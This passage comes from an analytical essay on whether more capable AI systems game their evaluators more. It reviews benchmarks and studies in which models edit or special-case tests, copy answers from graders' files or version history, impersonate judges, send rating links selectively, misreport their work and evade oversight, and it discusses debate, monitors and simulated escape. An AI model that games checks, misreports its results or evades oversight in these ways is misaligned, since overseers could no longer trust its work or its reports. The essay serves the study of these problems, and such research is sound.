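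Knowledge of the subject also seems to help a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is consistent with the second premise, but it compares people who differ in knowledge, not models that differ in skill. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their judges' ability. A direct test would train a series of increasingly capable models on approval in the same way, have the same judges assess their work, and measure whether the gap between approval and correctness grows.

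## Whether more capable AI systems game their evaluation more

Models of different capability are easier to compare when the evaluator is a program, because a program costs little to run and applies the same standard every time. Most of the evidence on whether gaming grows with capability therefore concerns automated tests. Gaming a test can take different skills from influencing a person. Copying an answer out of a hidden file, for example, takes knowledge of computers rather than people, so a model could get better at one while getting worse at the other. The reasoning about relative returns still applies to tests, which developers use both to train models and to judge the models' work.

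### The car that never joins the motorway

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in an Atari game and in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. They rewarded the agents using nine flawed measures and separately tracked the outcomes they actually wanted. They then made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger without changing the task or the measure.

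In one traffic simulation, agents were scored on average speed, though the real aim was short journeys. Small agents steered a car from the slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large agents left the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average journey took longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

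In five of the nine cases, larger agents did worse at the intended goal, and in four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a particular size. This resembles the capability trap that Wang and Huang conjecture, except that the agents did not alter the evaluation itself. In the other four cases, larger agents did not do worse. One of these cases rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and so also scored more points, which was the intended goal.

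Because the task and the measure stayed the same, this is good evidence that greater capability can cause gaming. It is weaker evidence about today's models, because Pan and colleagues' agents learned one task each by trial and error and could not have guessed what their designers wanted, as a language model often can. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares models of several sizes that answer questions about images, reports that larger models gamed the reward less. Even so, a model with 32 billion parameters gamed it 11.9 per cent of the time under the better of two reward rules.

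### Impossible tests and hidden tests

Two coding benchmarks also give conflicting results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For instance, if a correct program returns 2, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told models to prioritise the instructions over the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test's inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

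More capable models generally cheated more, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models on the original tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of one set of short, self-contained problems.

*SpecBench* measures gaming on tasks that can be completed. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The gap used to measure gaming is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage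 of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models passed far fewer hidden tests than stronger models did, so stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 or 28 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

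But a gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from honest failure. In one database, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share information. The database passed all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones, and the researchers do not regard this as deliberate. In another run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search procedure had found a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but it selected the table because of its higher visible score.

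Deliberate exploits like this table were rare, so the trend across models in *SpecBench* probably reflects mostly differences in competence. A weak model that tries to do the task properly will often pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Adding combined tests to the visible set helped with some tasks but not others. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 in the database task but raised it by 25 points in the compiler task, apparently because agents could not meet all the new demands at once. *SpecBench* measured capability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which is a crude guide to skill at building software.

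*ImpossibleBench* has the opposite bias. It counts only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat but cannot make its program pass gets the same score as one that does not try. The two benchmarks would therefore tend to produce opposite trends even if all models were equally inclined to game their evaluation.

### Ability and tendency

The ability to game a test and the tendency to do so can change separately. When Zhong and colleagues changed only the instructions on one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain any test that contradicted the task. The strict instructions reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. They helped less on the larger software tasks, but giving GPT-5 a way to hand a flawed task back to a person cut its cheating there from 54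 per cent to 9 per cent. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was equally skilled throughout, so differences this large make it hard to tell from a single cheating rate how cheating changes with capability.

Training also affects how often models game their instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in maths and coding. Across eight settings, the second model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on the outputs of reasoning models.

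Some of the increase came from the models' greater ability. In one setting, an agent has to complete several written tasks, one of which is blank, and it games the check if it invents an answer to the blank one. Some earlier models could not get far enough to do this.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long models reason before they answer. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. More reasoning can help a model find a loophole or notice that it should not use one.

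*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up code, each of which could also be completed by a shortcut. In one log search, the honest route took about eight steps, but o3 finished in two by finding the grader's index file and copying the answers. The hard versions in the table add data, decoys and tighter limits but leave the shortcuts unchanged.

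| Model | Success on standard tasks | Gaming, standard tasks | Gaming, hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, but only o3 gamed the standard tasks. The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and V3 mainly on examples. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and gaming was only about 0.26. Even that may overstate the link, because a model that takes a shortcut can still count as successful.

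*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates the two more directly by testing whether a model can predict what a flawed test will accept. In three families of small models, the versions trained to follow instructions predicted this better than the versions without that training, but their safety training partly kept them from acting on their predictions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evidence, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons across models.

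Reasoning training has probably raised both capability and gaming, so the two would rise together even if greater capability did not cause gaming. They could also stop rising together once developers start to train against gaming.

### Successive generations

Evidence from recent models fits this account. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models read the records of 3,810 attempts in which an AI agent had passed a task. The researchers counted an attempt as gaming only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited a loophole that affected its result. Two of the researchers checked 39 records by hand and agreed with each other on 31. The language models reached the same verdict on all 31.

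The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing real software. Agents could often find the official fix in the project's version history and copy it.

| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
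| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Gaming thus rose steeply and then fell steeply within each company's products. The fall is partly an artefact of comparing only tasks that a model passed, because a task drops out of the count if a model stops copying the answer and then fails. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had gamed 24 and Fable 5.1 gamed 4. So at least 20 tasks went from a copied answer to a pass without confirmed gaming.

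Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the earlier evaluation runs they analyzed differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the version history. A newer model may have stopped copying answers because it could no longer reach them, and the earlier rise may partly reflect easier access.

Developers' own reports also show that some newer models game their evaluations less than earlier ones. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged gaming, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 20 per cent and Opus 4.6's to 37.5. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, similar instructions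 cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent but raised Opus 4.6's from 24 to 31.6.

A model can game one benchmark rarely and another often. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, recorded gaming rates from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Opus 4.6. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play text games with access to files, some of which offered ways to cheat. GPT-5.4 never opened the files that contained solutions, but exploited planted bugs in 28 per cent of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solutions in 10 per cent of runs and read its opponent's private instructions in 60 per cent.

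Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues ranked, the correlation between cheating and winning honestly was 0.33. It dropped to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player, which rarely cheated. Among the other 11 models, stronger players cheated about as much as weaker ones.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) called the evidence for reward hacking only "weakly plausible", because rates were low and nobody had confirmed that it emerges in natural conditions. Their review covers models up to mid-2025. Luo and colleagues found more recent and much more frequent gaming, and it occurred on ordinary benchmarks rather than tests designed to elicit it.

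### Harder work brings gaming back

One hypothesis could reconcile several of these results. A model may game a task when honest work is difficult for it, so gaming falls as the model gets better at a fixed set of tasks and returns when people assign harder ones. In the two-activity model, this means dividing the agent's productivity by the difficulty of the task, d:

i/e = (b·d/(v·a))²

Doubling productivity on the same task cuts the time the beginner spends on influence from an hour to 16 minutes, but that time goes back up to an hour if the task also becomes twice as hard. It exceeds an hour only if tasks get harder faster than the agent's productivity grows, if visibility falls, or if the agent gets better at influence. The hypothesis therefore predicts that gaming will persist as models improve, but not that it will grow.

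Thaman's hard versions of the tasks are the best test of whether difficulty increases gaming, because the available shortcuts stay the same. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Gaming rose in all 13 models, and the average rate doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not gamed the standard tasks, the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses gaming only below some threshold of complexity, but two levels of difficulty are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual increase.

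Roth and colleagues tested models on games at five levels of difficulty. To make the games harder, they allowed fewer guesses in a word game, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models cheated more as the games got harder, though each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. In a separate experiment with ten word games in a row, models often started to cheat only after several games, and once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again.

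Studies with less control over difficulty had similar results. Agents in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gamed more on tasks that models took longer to solve. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), more of the eight models tended to try to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, and the two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were among those with the steadiest scores.

The same thing seems to happen during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier problems began to game their reward about 70 training steps later than models trained on hard ones. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began around when honest performance stopped improving or started to fall. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a task going badly. In one model,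 Qwen, this signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

The study of job applicants who claimed experience of things that do not exist also fits the hypothesis, since the less able applicants faked more on the same questionnaire. But people apply for harder jobs as they become more able, and an applicant who is honest about a job within reach might exaggerate for one beyond it. The study covered only entry-level posts, so it could not show whether faking returns when more able people apply for harder jobs.

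### Where difficulty does not explain gaming

Models game some harder tasks less. *Countdown-Code* reports less gaming on LeetCode, a set of difficult programming problems, than on an easier set. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found more gaming on easy coding problems than on hard ones. In their coding settings, one test was wrong, and a model gamed the task by passing every test, including the wrong one. The model still had to solve the rest of the problem, so a harder problem made both cheating and honest work harder. In the formula, b falls as d rises, and the two cancel out. The amount of gaming seems to depend on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut. Roth and colleagues found that models cheated less when the shortcut itself was harder to find.

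The hypothesis explains the changes between generations less well. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed the same 104 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. On 70 of them, only the newer model had a confirmed case of gaming. Those tasks should have been easier for the newer model, so under this hypothesis it should have gamed them less. Unless differences in access explain the change, the newer model had a stronger tendency to take shortcuts, whether or not it needed them.

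Task difficulty also has a smaller effect than training in Thaman's results. Harder tasks doubled the average gaming rate, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed standard tasks more than 20 times as often as V3. Opus 4.5 gamed hard tasks a tenth as often as o3 gamed standard ones. So the hypothesis better predicts which tasks a given model will game than which models will game most.

Some tasks offer no shortcut. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no gaming by any agent on a set of competition maths problems, while its judge flagged most runs on another benchmark. On tasks that could be gamed, Claude Fable 5 used the widest range of methods, including reporting its score on part of a test as its score on the whole test. The GPT models gamed rarely, mostly by rerunning the same procedure with different random starting points and keeping the best result.

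More capable models may also find exploits that less capable models miss. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, cites several sources that observe more complex exploits with more steps. This is some evidence that skill at gaming grows with other skills, which would make the hypothesis too optimistic. More complex exploits also make falling rates of gaming harder to interpret, since a judge can count only the gaming it recognises.

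### When a person is the evaluator

A few of these results concern people's judgments. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a customer-service model must send each customer a link to rate its performance. A model games its ratings by sending the link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones. In another setting, an email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message that recommends replacing it. In both, the model affects human judgment by controlling what people see or who gets to judge.

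Reasoning training increased gaming by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, including these two. The training consisted largely of problems with automatic checks, so it is not surprising that it mainly increased gaming of such checks. The smaller rise in the other settings suggests that some of the tendency carries over to other kinds of evaluation, but the average does not show how much carries over to evaluation by people.

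A model's summaries of its own code are a more direct case. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's system card, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised its coding work dishonestly 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 gamed 73 per cent of the tasks in Luo and colleagues' comparison. The dishonesty and gaming rates come from different tests, and the dishonesty rates are Anthropic's own, but together they suggest that a model can game automated tests often and still describe its work to people fairly honestly.

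## Whether evaluation can keep pace with the agent

In some kinds of work, visibility does not fall as the agent's skill outgrows the evaluator's, contrary to the second premise of the argument about capable agents. The clearest example is a recent proof in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second, day and night. Mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day.

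### Checking 17 million lines

They could do this because Alpöge had published a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for such proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof rests on the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer usually checks the steps.

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no errors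 in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the result depends.

Alpöge's reputation and Claude's ability did not affect the outcome. Unlike Hakenes and Schnabel's bank regulator, a proof checker does not have to be as sophisticated as the agent. It is much worse than Claude at finding proofs, but it checks a proof that people sought for 167 years as reliably as it checks a student's exercise. In the two-activity model, the visibility of correctness is 1 and the return to influence is 0.

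An agent could still try to influence the result in other ways, such as proving something easier than the title suggests. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the theorem too easy would not. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume so.

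Another way is to exploit a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might use one instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The same family of models therefore strengthened both the agent and the evaluator. Greater reliability did not make checking slower. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

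### Work without an exact check

An exact check needs a precise definition of success that the agent cannot manipulate and a quick procedure for determining whether the work meets it. AI is making such checks possible for more work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put a 166-page OpenAI paper into checkable form. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. In a talk called *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

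Compression is well suited to proof because its main requirement fits in one sentence: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. Long software projects rarely have a specification this simple. Much of the work is finding out what the program should do, and a proof shows only that the program meets the written specification.

Strategy is harder to evaluate because a company follows one strategy at a time and learns the outcome years later, and that outcome depends partly on luck. The quality of advice depends partly on what the client wants, which the client may not know at the start. Research judgment includes choosing which problems deserve a decade of work, and no checker can determine whether that choice is right.

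Even in mathematics, somebody has to judge whether a formal statement means what it should. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in the subject. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post on Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

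### Two advisers instead of one

An evaluator with no exact check can get help from an assistant as capable as the agent. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the debaters are equally skilled. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether right or wrong.

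In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the judges' advisers could read.

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, mostly by having them draft up to 16 arguments and submit the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as lone advisers did. Persuasive skill improved the case for the right answer most when an opponent attacked the wrong one.

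This is a direct but narrow exception to the second premise. Only the language-model judges saw advisers of varying persuasiveness, since the human judges saw only strong ones. The advisers knew more than the judges but did not reason better. Debate worked partly because a tool marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues expect that without it a debater could invent a different story. The lone adviser also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary adviser would not do. Much of the harm came from what such advisers left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

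In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those with a single adviser. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the debate group started unusually low and ended slightly above that level. Some of its gain may therefore be recovery from a bad start. The final nine-point gap between the groups could also be due to chance, since each had fewer than a hundred people.

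Among AI judges with no prior view, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48. A judge seems to need some ability of its own to benefit from a debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a critic say whether the solution was right, and a weaker judge decide. The critic helped in three of five critic-judge pairings, cutting the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave almost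 all of the benefit, so the compute-heavy back-and-forth of debate may be unnecessary for judging finished work.

The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers who worked through their disagreements together helped the weakest judge more than debaters did, by 6.3 per cent on average. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

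### Training against a weaker judge

An agent trained on millions of a judge's verdicts is more dangerous to that judge than one that argues once. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. RLAIF is human-feedback training with an AI in place of the human raters. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

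When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and did not collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when an exact answer-checker provided the reward. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

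But the critic is an agent too, and its reward also depends on the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer prevented this but cut short some explanations the judge could have used. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. These results come from mathematics problems with definite answers, and persuasion may be harder to tell from sound reasoning on other kinds of problems.

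### Oversight as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success depend on the capability gap between it and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which predict results in chess: a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. Models played four games in which one side tried to defeat the other's oversight, and the researchers estimated how each side's skill at the game rises with its general ability.

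At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed in 51.7 per cent of debates, 13.5 per cent of games of Mafia (where villagers try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0 per cent of attempts to spot a backdoor in code and 9.4 per cent of simulated attempts by an AI to escape its developer. The debate figure is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would score by tossing a coin. Larger gaps lowered the success rates further. These results are good support for the second premise when the evaluator's ability stays fixed.

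Evaluators can improve along with the agents they evaluate. In Mafia, overseers gained more from extra general ability than the models they were watching, so oversight would get easier if both sides improved by the same amount. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more than overseers, but only because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model.

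A developer can also cross a wide gap in steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and that an overseer facing a model of equal general ability has a 400-point advantage in the game. The formulas of Engels and colleagues give these chances:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
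|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Splitting the gap in ability between evaluator and agent into smaller steps makes each step safer, but every step has to succeed, so four steps do better than eight. Splitting the gap does not help in a game that favours the agent at equal ability. These estimates come from models that the researchers told to misbehave. The researchers measured general ability by visitors' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which have some of the weaknesses that the measure is supposed to help study.

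### Authors who can consult the reviewer

Scientific peer review is a real contest of this kind, with AI on both sides. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes how papers that are easier to produce put pressure on reviewers, conferences respond with AI reviewers, and authors then adapt to the AI reviewers. One automated system produced 166 complete papers. Of the 140 that received structured reviews, only 11.4 per cent reached an average score of six on a conference-style scale. At the 2026 AAAI conference, each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got an AI review within a day, though the AI gave no score and replaced no human reviewer.

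The survey includes some evidence that visibility is falling. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew by 25 per cent a year before ChatGPT and 59 per cent a year afterwards, and acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. The study behind these figures suggests that reviewers have less time for each paper and that good prose no longer signals careful work. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and other things also changed in those years.

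AI tools also seem to improve the ability to influence evaluators faster than the ability to do productive work in research. Experts often preferred versions of papers in which an AI had improved only the presentation. When agents had to answer reviewers' criticisms of 12 papers with new experiments and code, their revisions were much worse than the human ones and sometimes contained fabricated results.

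Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed tests overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be in use. A fixed test uses papers whose authors could not consult the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 5 per cent of weak papers in such a test. An author with access to the same model could reword a weak paper 20 times and submit whichever version it rated highest. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of approval, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was approved. The true figure would be lower if the reviewer's errors depended more on a paper's content than on its wording. Human reviewers also have quirks, but an author cannot privately test 20 versions of a paper on the person who will review it.

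Controlled studies show that authors can use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. Some public manuscripts also contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. A higher score alone does not prove manipulation, since clearer writing can also raise it. Wang and colleagues found much less direct evidence of how authors adapt once a conference introduces rules against such tactics.

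A conference could keep its reviewing model secret or choose one at random from several. Hiding the evaluator's identity reduced favouritism among Chinese civil servants. But these measures protect less than they seem to if the models make the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. An author who learned to please one would probably please most of the others.

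### When assistance outpaces skill

The two-activity model gives an estimate of how much a good assistant can help an evaluator. The expert in case C, whose manager saw 45 per cent of any improvement, spent five of ten hours on influence. If a critic helped the manager see 90 per cent, the expert would spend two hours on influence, and the real quality of the report would rise from 4.47 to 5.66. If the critic also exposed enough flattery to halve the effect of flattery on the manager, the expert would spend about 35 minutes on influence.

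Whether assistance can keep doing this as agents improve depends mainly on whether the ability to find flaws grows faster than the ability to hide or bury them. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A critic that is a copy of the agent improves whenever the agent does, which is the main attraction of debate. But it also shares the agent's blind spots, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

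Confirming an objection must also be easier for the evaluator than finding it. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it crash, and a critic of a summary can point to the sentence in the source that contradicts it, but a critic of a corporate strategy can usually offer only another opinion. Assistance is therefore most likely to help evaluation keep pace with the agent when a large judgment can be broken into small checks, and least likely when the evaluator has to choose between conflicting expert opinions.

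The critic's reward also matters. In the mathematics experiment, instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it received more reward for attacking every solution. Evaluators also need to keep changing or hiding some of their tests, since even a good test becomes less useful if the agent can practice against it.

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people felt at least 75 per cent confident in their judgments on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right. Evaluators can set aside uncertain judgments when sorting answers in training, but a client who needs advice by a deadline cannot always wait for a confident judge.

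### The price of rewarding only what can be checked

One response would be to give capable agents only work that can be checked exactly, or to reward them only for the part that is checked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers illustrates the risk, since paying teachers for test scores draws their effort away from whatever the tests leave out.

In mathematics, verification has already outpaced explanation in at least one case. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft that tries to explain it in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, although a computer has verified the whole original proof. Mathematicians value a proof partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, which a checker does not assess. An agent rewarded only for passing the check has no reason to make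 its proof easy to understand.

Claude agents took eleven days to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a task for which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

Easier checking can also lead to wider use of a bad criterion. Hill gives the example of a company that used to examine a tenth of its transactions and can now examine all of them. If the criterion is wrong, the company now applies it to every transaction, and employees have more reason to tailor their work to it.

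Training also favors work that is easy to check. Elasky and colleagues note that models rival the best people in areas where a program can verify the answer, but lag in areas such as creative writing and designing experiments, where developers rely on ratings by people or other models. As the checkable work improves, the agent's remaining chances to influence its evaluator are in the work people find hardest to judge.
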